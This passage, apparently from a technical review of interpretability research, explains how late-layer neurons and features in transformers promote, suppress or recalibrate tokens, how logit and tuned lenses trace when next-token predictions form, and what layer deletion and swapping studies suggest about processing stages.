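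### Reading a neuron through the unembedding

The unembedding contains one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream. A neuron's direct effect on the logit of token t is therefore

change in logit = a(uₜ · w) / σ

Here, a is the neuron's activation, w is its output weight vector, uₜ is the token's unembedding vector, and σ is the number the final normalisation divides the stream by. Researchers can compute uₜ · w for the whole vocabulary from the weights alone, then see which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers most.

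Suppose a late neuron fires at the ends of sentences and, after division by σ, its product is 0.9 for " The" and −0.6 for " the". An activation of 2 then raises the logit of " The" by 1.8 and lowers that of " the" by 1.2. The logit of " The" rises by 3 relative to that of " the", so after the softmax the ratio of their probabilities is e³, or about 20, times larger. If " the" was twice as likely as " The" before, " The" is now ten times as likely as " the". If the neuron treats other words the same way, capitalised tokens will fill the top of its list and lower-case ones the bottom.

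This method covers only the direct path to the output. Later layers also use the neuron's output and may cancel it or turn it into something else, so the method works best near the end of the network. The method also treats σ as fixed, although σ depends on the whole stream, including the neuron's own contribution. The weights don't show when the neuron fires, or with which sign. In Llama models an activation can be negative, and the neuron then lowers the logits of the tokens at the top of its list.

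A vector's top tokens can also seem related by chance. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for any given vector would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Every vector therefore has a list of top tokens, and people can easily find a pattern in that list even if the vector has no clear meaning.

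### Neurons that promote sets of related tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) controlled for this by including random vectors. They studied a 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and took the output weights of ten random neurons from each layer. Graduate students examined the 30 tokens that each neuron promoted most and noted any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens, which took 8.5 minutes per neuron on average. One GPT-2 neuron promoted tokens including "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

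In GPT-2, 37% of the neurons' top tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55% and 23%. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the patterns, but much less of those based on meaning. In GPT-2, patterns based on meaning covered about 25% of the neurons' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'.

The patterns also appeared outside the late layers, covering between 20% and 65% of the top tokens in GPT-2, depending on the layer. This may be because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early neuron that adds information about the current word can look as if it were predicting that word.

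WikiLM's vocabulary consists of about 268,000 whole words, so it never has to produce a word in pieces. Its neurons still promote sets of related words, which supports the broad claim about retokenization but is not evidence for or against the narrow one.

To study how a token becomes the leading candidate, Geva and colleagues then ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and examined the ten neurons that contributed most to the residual stream at each layer. When the model's eventual choice took the lead for good, these neurons each raised its score by 1.3 on average, and the strongest raised it by 8.5. When a leading token lost the lead, their average effect on its score was only 0.1. Tokens thus seem to fall behind mainly because neurons promote other tokens. In the last two layers, however, some of the dominant neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

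An intervention confirmed that these lists can predict what neurons do. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3, a fairly high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. Neurons don't normally stay at a constant high value, so the result shows what these neurons can do to the output more clearly than what they usually do.

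### Prediction and suppression by depth

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that started training from different random weights, to find where in the network such neurons occur. Each version has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. In one version, 1,253 neurons fired on much the same text as neurons in the others. Almost all of these neurons in the later layers had one of three simple effects on the output.

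| Type of neuron | Effect on the logits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of tokens | Numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of tokens | Tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers the others |

A space at the start of a GPT-2 token usually marks a new word, so the partition neuron in the table favours starting a new word over continuing the current one, without determining which word comes next.

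The researchers identified these types from the statistics of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary, so they could classify every neuron without reading lists of tokens. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network onwards, and at the very end the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. The pattern was nearly identical in all five versions, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so GPT-2's shared matrix can't be the cause of the pattern.

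This is better evidence for the broad claim than the lists of related tokens, because it shows a difference between late layers and the rest. It also qualifies Geva's account, in which neurons build predictions by promoting tokens, because late layers also do a good deal of suppressing.

Oddly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for example, tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons estimate the same thing with partly independent errors, so together they give a better-calibrated probability. If the prediction neurons alone gave years a 95% probability in contexts where a year follows 80% of the time, some suppression would improve the model's predictions.

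*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a follow-up from 2025, reports that zeroing neurons that recur across training runs changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing other neurons. But the recurring neurons in early layers appeared especially important, so this effect can't be attributed to the neurons that write the output.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium puzzled Gurnee's team. It had some of the largest weights in the model, yet it barely changed any token's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron was presumably doing something useful. The team found that forcing its activation up made the model less certain while mostly leaving the ranking of the correct token alone, and called it an entropy neuron. (Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over different tokens.)

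In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, so they have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions. This makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger σ, which shrinks everything else in the vector.

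Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles σ, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, once with σ free to change and once with σ held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding σ constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. Measuring only their direct effects on the logits would have made these neurons appear to do very little. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

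One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small reduces the loss from confident mistakes, as it did in one passage where the model read "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy". The neuron also fires when a passage repeats, which makes the model very sure of what comes next. When researchers kept the neuron's activity from rising above its earlier average during a repeated passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

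Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. One of them, in Pythia 410M, makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This moves predictions towards the overall frequencies, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

These studies of neurons date from 2022 to 2025 and cover models with no more than about seven billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They also show that late layers do more than turn meanings into tokens, since some of their neurons adjust the model's confidence in an output that other components have largely determined.

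### Output features in larger models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a version of the transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Many features in late layers were what they call output features, such as "say Austin", which are easiest to describe by the token they promote.

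Such features are easy to mislabel from the text that activates them alone, since that text may have little in common except what comes next. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, addressed this with an automatic labelling method that also considers the tokens a feature promotes most. Lin (2025) described the method in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*.

In one of Ameisen's examples, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which is a single token apart from a marker for capitals. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features for the right letter in the right position. These led to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in Layer 13 and beyond. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected. The model had to combine three letters into one token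 here, so converting meanings into tokens does not always mean breaking a word up.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin" features. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The output features therefore depended on more abstract ones. The researchers say this arrangement is common and broadly consistent with the account Elhage's team proposed.

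The order isn't strict, since some features in the first layer affected the output directly, and "Texas" features promoted "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The examples are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the learned features preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The interventions are more reliable than the traced connections because the researchers ran them in the original model.

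Suppression near the output also occurs in these models. Just before Haiku writes "Austin", a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" often becomes active. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, but they don't know why there are so many of them or why they are prominent only in late layers. Because these features resemble GPT-2's suppression neurons, those neurons are probably not a quirk of small, old models.

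### Different splits of the same prompt

If early layers remove the effects of tokenization and late layers bring tokens back, two ways of splitting the same prompt might produce similar states in the middle of the network and more different ones at the end. Jain, Day and Can (2026) report what looks like this pattern in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. They use "retokenization" in a third sense, to mean replacing a prompt's standard split with another valid one.

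Researchers gave OLMo-2 7B, an open model, programming problems split into tokens in both the standard way and alternative ways. At several layers, they measured how far the alternative splits moved the residual stream at the prompt's last token. During training, the average displacement shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. They conclude that the network suppresses differences caused by the split in its early and middle layers and accentuates them in the final one.

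The increase at the end is weak evidence for retokenization. According to the paper, the final layer it plots differs from the previous one only by a normalisation step, so neurons and attention heads can't have caused the difference between them. Normalisation can increase the displacement by changing the scale. For example, multiplying two vectors by five also multiplies the distance between them by five, without changing their directions. Normalisation also applies a learned weight to each dimension, which could amplify the dimensions in which the splits differ. Measuring the angle between the vectors would help distinguish these effects.

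Prompts with typos produced the same pattern, so it isn't specific to tokenization either. The shrinking in earlier layers is easier to interpret, and it fits the evidence that models rebuild words that are split in unusual ways.

Some differences do reach the output. Jain and colleagues gave the model many different splits of each problem and always took its most likely next token. The model wrote a variety of programs, and solved a few problems that it had failed to solve by random sampling from the standard split. For the same number of prompt tokens, however, random sampling solved more problems overall.

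### Whether late layers spell out stored words

None of this shows that late neurons write out a stored word piece by piece. To do that, the model would have to form a representation of the whole word at the position before "unhappiness", and the late layers would have to raise the score of "un". After "un" is added to the text, the next position starts from the embedding of "un", so the model would have to bring the intended word there through attention or work it out again from the context. A late neuron would then have to combine the intended word with "un" to raise the score of "h". This is an AND, like the one that detects a phrase, except that one of its inputs is a word the model has not finished writing.

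The neuron that helps produce "st" + "rag" + "glers" fits this description, but it may only have learned which token often follows "st".

Later experiments show that a model can write out several tokens from a single vector. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 2 do this with words split into several tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to the names of people, places and other entities. The researchers inserted the hidden state at a name's last token into the model in place of an embedding, along with a "task vector" trained to make the model write out the name. Success shows that the hidden state contains enough information to produce every token of the name. It doesn't show which layers turn it into tokens, because the hidden state enters at the bottom of the network and passes through all of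 them.

Copying is a more natural case. When a word of several tokens appears for a second time, a model can copy it token by token or as a unit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) presents evidence that models do both, using different attention heads. The heads that copy whole words attend to the end of the earlier occurrence, where information about the complete word tends to be. They could therefore supply the word before the model has output any of its tokens, as the narrow claim requires. The paper used interventions to find these heads, but they supply the word only as a unit, and some other component still has to convert it into tokens in order.

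Experiments on rhyming poems provide causal evidence that models sometimes represent a word well before writing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey's team inhibited "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

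Studies of rhyme planning in open models have found mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers patched activations in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In some cases the information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break, but other models relied on the earlier word throughout. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering rhyme features changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling would in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. These studies concern a word planned several words ahead, so they don't test how a model writes the pieces of one word in order.

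One of Haiku's late features becomes active just before "rabbit". It lowers the score of that token but raises the scores of "ra" and "bit", so its output seems to connect the word to more than one way of writing it. But the model wrote "rabbit" as a single token in the poem, so the feature wasn't producing the word in pieces there.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) studied four models as they spelled tokens letter by letter on request. It found more neurons involved in producing the first letter than the third, and the later letters depended on neurons more specific to the case at hand. This task requires neurons that track position within a word, but the model is following an explicit instruction to produce letters, which may have little in common with writing "unhappiness" in an ordinary sentence.

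The narrow claim is much less well tested than detokenization. For the early layers, Busigin and Pinter patched attention and MLP outputs in matched pairs of words across twelve models. No published study appears to have done the same for words a model is about to generate.

A comparable experiment could use two passages that both end in "un" + "h", one leading to "unhappiness" and the other to a different word, and swap their middle-layer representations of the upcoming word. If late neurons spell out stored words, the neurons that make "appiness" more likely should then activate in the passage that was leading to the other word. Swapping the late neurons' activations instead would prove little, because almost any large change that close to the output alters the prediction.

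## When the next-token prediction forms

A model might work with meanings until the last few layers, or it might form a rough guess at the next token almost from the start and correct it in later layers. The neurons near the output that raise and lower token probabilities don't show which happens, so researchers decode the residual stream at every layer and record where the model's eventual choice first becomes the top-ranked token.

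### What the logit lens found, and why it fails early

*interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the lens returns the input token when applied before the first layer. After one layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final prediction than like the input, contrary to the expectation in *interpreting GPT* that the input token would fade gradually.

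The early predictions were often plausible but wrong. In a passage about the language model GPT-3, the lens first gave "oreceptor" after "aut" (as in "autoreceptor") and only later the correct "oregressive".

An addendum to the post softened the claim about the input. The input token immediately dropped from first place in the ranking, but in many cases it still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens. The rare word "plasma" stayed especially easy to read. This agrees with the results of Feucht and colleagues, whose probes could still identify the current token after the early layers at most positions.

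The logit lens has a built-in weakness. Let h be the stream at some layer, r the sum of everything the later layers add, and U the unembedding:

model's output = U · LayerNorm(h + r)

logit lens = U · LayerNorm(h)

The lens treats r as zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that r need not be zero even on average. If the later layers always raise the score of "the", the lens omits that increase and gives "the" too low a score at every earlier layer. Different layers may also represent the same property along different directions, while the unembedding fits only the directions used in the last layer.

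These errors can be large. Belrose and colleagues compared GPT-Neo 2.7B's predictions, averaged over many texts, with the lens's averages. At most layers, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers, so the input token's sudden disappearance in GPT-2 isn't a general result.

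### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by training a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

tuned lens = U · LayerNorm(Ah + b)

The vector b approximates the average of what later layers add, and A converts the layer's directions into those the unembedding uses. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one, so predicting the true next token better than the model does not lower the loss.

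*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses in a 12-layer model on about 205,000 tokens of text. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction was the true next token.

| Point in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
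| After Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens's top guess was right at some layer for 47% of tokens, but right at the end for only 39%. So for at least 8% of tokens, later layers replaced a correct guess, though some of those early guesses were probably right by luck.

### Common words come first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top guess for the next token.

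In Pythia, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common early guesses differed from the final prediction. Almost all of the few early guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens also changed. The other three models followed a similar pattern, which Gupta and colleagues call "guess-then-refine".

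They attribute this to the lack of information in the early layers. A predictor with no information about a passage does best by always predicting the most common token, and the first layers have gathered little context and retrieved few facts.

A layer's top guess can have a low probability. If the layer's decoded prediction gives "the" a probability of 6% and every other token less, "the" is the top guess, even though it has a 94% chance of being wrong by the same prediction. A different token can therefore become the top guess in a later layer without the network ever having strongly predicted "the".

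### Whether the lens supplies the guesses

A trained lens might also produce such guesses by itself. If the stream after the first layer held no information about the next token, training would make the lens ignore h and use b to reproduce the model's average prediction, which is the fixed prediction with the lowest expected divergence. The lens would then name the same common token for every passage.

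Gupta and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by comparing each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final layer. The two matched closely, so the tuned lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored h and always output the final layer's average probabilities would also pass this test.

In a stronger control, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so it counted about as much as a far rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. These predictions therefore didn't depend on the frequency of "the" in training, although the lens may have learned from other common words to promote common words as a group.

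Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the training method should appear at every layer, since they trained every layer's lens with the same loss. This argument is less convincing, because a lens relies on overall token frequencies only where the residual stream contains little other information about the next token. We would therefore expect the bias mainly in early layers.

The logit lens gives the opposite result, ranking mostly rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode those layers. Rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary, so when the lens produces nonsense, its top token will usually be rare.

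Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model also uses. At Layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, they erased directions from the stream one at a time. The directions whose removal most affected the lens's prediction also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they also compared how an intervention changed the lens's prediction with how it changed the output. The two changes agreed less in early layers, where the common guesses appear.

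The evidence suggests that the first layers hold little information about the next token that a linear map can extract, but it doesn't establish that "the" is a candidate in the model itself. A lens trained with b alone would be a useful baseline, because any difference between its guesses and the full lens's must come from the stream.

### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues then grouped the predictions by part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around Layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to Layer 20.

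Part of this gap follows from the early preference for common tokens. A lens that keeps predicting "the" is right whenever the final prediction is "the". In Pythia, if 75 of every 100 first-layer guesses are among the ten most common tokens and a fifth of those guesses match the final prediction, there are about 15 matches. About 33 of every 100 final predictions are among those ten tokens, so nearly half of these would count as predicted from the first layer, whether or not the model had done any computation specific to the passage.

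Evidence from the plain logit lens is less open to this problem. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied it to models trained to reason at length and measured at which layer the whole predicted distribution came close to the final one. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B answered a science question, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers. Numbers after "+" or "=" settled late, as did the symbols of the final answer. The number "13" settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. The difference between easy and hard tokens is therefore probably real, even if the tuned lens exaggerates it.

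### What multi-token answers imply

Gupta and colleagues used facts whose answers have one, two or three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, and kept only cases that the model got right. For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around Layer 27, the second at Layer 20 and the third at Layer 12. These results don't fit the idea that late layers spell out a stored answer one token at a time, since every token should then become the top prediction only in those layers.

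Continuing a name thus seems easy. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is a likely next token whatever the question was, and a layer that recognises the phrase can promote it. The averages come from different sets of prompts (409 for the first token and 924 for the third), so the prompts may explain some of the difference. But the 15-layer gap is large, and the other models also predicted later tokens at earlier layers.

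This is evidence against a fixed late stage that every continuation must pass through. Late neurons could still help with spelling, because a token can rank first at Layer 12 with a low probability that late neurons then raise. Also, "York" and "City" are whole words, so continuing this name is a different task from writing "unhappiness" piece by piece.

GPT-2's "oreceptor" suggests that how deep in the network a prediction forms depends on whether the continuation needs context. The early layers completed "aut" to make a real word, but only later layers produced the word that fitted the passage. One could test this with answers that share a first token. After "New", the model might predict "York" in early layers from frequency alone, but need more layers to predict "Delhi", which depends on the question. If the late layers do spell out intended words, they should matter most in cases like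 "Delhi".

The first token of a correct multi-token answer also became the top prediction later than a single-token answer did. This happened at around Layer 25 in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, compared with Layer 15 in Pythia and Layer 20 in Llama for single-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. That would support the idea that it represents a name before writing it.

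However, tokenizers keep frequent names whole, so the longer answers are probably also more obscure. The gap disappeared for wrong answers, although later tokens still came sooner than first ones. The anticipation account doesn't predict that the gap would disappear, because a wrong three-token name needs as much anticipation as a right one.

### Settling depth in newer models

A token can become the model's top guess at one layer and lose that place at a later one. Suppose the top guesses at Layers 0 to 5 are "the", "Paris", "the", "Paris", "Paris" and "Paris". "Paris" first reaches the top at Layer 1 but settles at Layer 3, where it begins to hold the top place through the final layer.

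*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured settling depth in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. If tokens were equally likely to settle at any depth, the share would be 25%.

The low figure for Llama is hard to interpret. Llama was the only model without further training after pretraining. Hu gave every model raw prompts and always took the most likely next token, which encourages loops. One 2,048-token run from Llama contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so Llama's tokens may have settled earlier than they would in ordinary writing. Hu also used only nine prompts, and the plain logit lens may make tokens appear to settle later than they do.

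When a prediction appears to settle also depends on the measure. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's complete list of logits with the final one. In gpt-oss-20B, the model with Hu's highest figure, the two were already similar in early layers, while the ten highest-ranked tokens kept changing. If two tokens have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny adjustment can swap them. When that happens in a late layer, Hu's measure counts the prediction as settling late, even though the prediction as a whole has hardly changed.

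Even so, the models can't easily do without their late layers. Wei and colleagues let models stop early whenever a layer's logits were close enough to the final ones, which a practical system couldn't know in advance. With accuracy losses limited to 5%, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on a general knowledge test, Llama 3 8B only 0.2%, and gpt-oss-20B 7.3%. The researchers applied the unembedding without a trained correction, so a tuned lens might allow more skipping.

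A prediction can also settle without anything we would call a decision. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, found that GPT-2 XL tends to fix its highest-ranked token first, then the second, then the third. They propose that the model treats these ranks as a series of tasks. But the same order appeared, less strongly, in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights.

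The spacing of the logits may explain part of this. If logits follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the logits of neighbouring top-ranked tokens shrinks with rank, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The small additions from late layers can then reorder the third and fourth tokens long after they have stopped changing which token ranks first.

### When an answer is readable and when the model uses it

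A probe may detect information in the residual stream that the model does not use in its prediction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that early in the training of Pythia 6.9B, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. The probe had learned the direction in which the two cases differed, but the unembedding did not yet use that direction.

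To test what models use, Gupta and colleagues patched activations between two tasks, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D and a sentiment test with answers "positive" and "negative". At one layer, they replaced the state at the answer position in the multiple-choice run with the state from the sentiment run.

When the state at the last position was swapped in an early layer of Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter, since later attention heads could read the multiple-choice question. When the swap was made in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", even though later heads could still read the question. By then, the state at the last position determined which kind of answer the model would give.

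The tuned lens predicted the layer of this change well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top guesses for sentiment although it wasn't an option. The experiment also doesn't show when a model chooses between A and B. Swapping states between two multiple-choice questions with different answers would test that.

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested particular answers to questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, Rana averaged a model's states for the questions it answered that way. A new question's state was usually closest to the average for its own answer, but only after a sudden jump at one layer, which was between 47% and 71% of the way through each of the four models.

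Just before the jump, this method already identified the answer for 28% to 35% of questions, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. Rana also took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted their states from the wrong answer's average to the right answer's average. Shifts before the jump corrected at most 1% of these answers. Shifts at 90% of the model's depth corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of equal size corrected 2% to 4%. The early states therefore contained readable information about the answer, but changing it didn't control the answer. Rana suggests that attention may bring the answer to the last position at the jump and overwrite whatever was there, but this is untested. The late shifts are large and close to the output, so they may work partly by writing in the answer directly.

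In Llama 3.1 8B, the jump came at Layer 15. Removing the directions that the unembedding uses for the answer words barely affected Rana's method late in the network, so the state contained more than a score for the next token. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the lens ranked single-token facts first in the vocabulary at around Layer 20. The delay is consistent with a model that retrieves an answer and then converts it into a token. But the lens's task was harder, because it had to rank the answer above some 128,000 tokens, while Rana's method had to pick a country from only 24.

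The answer that a probe reads may also be only the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied puzzles that Qwen3.5 4B solved by writing out its reasoning. They probed the last layer just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. Probes could not identify the upcoming mention at Layer 16 of 32, but did so 91% of the time at Layer 20.

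The balance between the two signals can change. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on exam questions with a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and probe had all changed, so the cause is unclear. The first result is still a reason to read the lenses with caution, because they decode the stream as a prediction of the next token. If "Paris" ranks first at Layer 20, the model may be about to write "Paris" as its answer, or as a possibility it will go on to reject.

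## Whether the layers divide into stages

The evidence so far concerns particular neurons, attention heads and predictions. If early layers detokenize and late layers retokenize, the effect of damaging a layer should depend on its depth. Measurements of whole layers should also change in the same order across different models.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

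A model can cope without a layer because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Suppose two neighbouring layers, f and g, receive a stream x:

normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

f deleted: x + g(x)

If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, the first two results are nearly equal. Deleting f removes everything it would have added, so it should do more harm than swapping. Lad and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers, which suggests that neighbouring layers there depend little on each other.

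Swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test for stages, however, because it would miss gradual boundaries. Swapping layers across a sharp boundary should be unusually harmful, and the researchers report unusual harm only near the two ends of the network.

The collapse after losing the first layer isn't good evidence of detokenization either. The damaged models spread their predictions over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which puts the current token into the format that later layers use. Without it, the rest of the network has no usable information about the current token, whether or not that token needs to be joined to others. In Llama 2 7B, most of the joining happens in the second and third layers.

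Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on these results, measurements on three more model families (Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), and earlier work by others.

| Stage | Proposed function | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens, and the model collapses without the first layer |
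| Feature engineering | Builds more abstract properties | Probes for meaning improve, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these properties into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs make larger additions |

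For the second stage, the researchers trained probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. In the layers where the probes were most accurate, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The model therefore seems to compute the word's meaning before using it to form a confident prediction.

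The third stage starts around the midpoint, and the density of prediction neurons peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. To test whether these neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from 24 tokens of context whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons beat probes on single neurons, and sometimes beat the model itself. But a probe with more neurons has more information, so it should do better even if the model never combines those neurons. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probe makes a yes-or-no prediction while the model predicts over its whole vocabulary.

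The name of the fourth stage fits only some models. In some Pythia models, the final layers make the logit lens's prediction less certain, flattening the distribution instead of sharpening it. This is less surprising given that late layers contain neurons that lower the model's confidence.

Lad and colleagues call the four stages a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are fuzzy. Attention shifts away from nearby tokens gradually, and heads that join word pieces are more common throughout the first half of the layers, not only in the first few. Lad and colleagues also warn that averaging over many tokens may hide differences between kinds of token. Such differences are likely, since "City" after "New York" becomes the top prediction long before the last layers.

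They also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which records how similar a layer's states are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely another layer's pattern of similarities matches. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers formed blocks, with layers more similar within a block than across blocks, though CKA can't show what the layers in a block do. Neighbouring layers are bound to be somewhat similar because they share most of their residual stream, but that alone wouldn't produce blocks.

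### Which layers affect later tokens

A layer can affect the next-token prediction at its own position, and it can also supply information that later positions read through attention. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed ten school maths problems, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

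relative change = |new contribution − original contribution| / |original contribution|

In one version, they skipped the layer at every position. In another, they skipped it only up to a chosen position and measured the change only at later positions.

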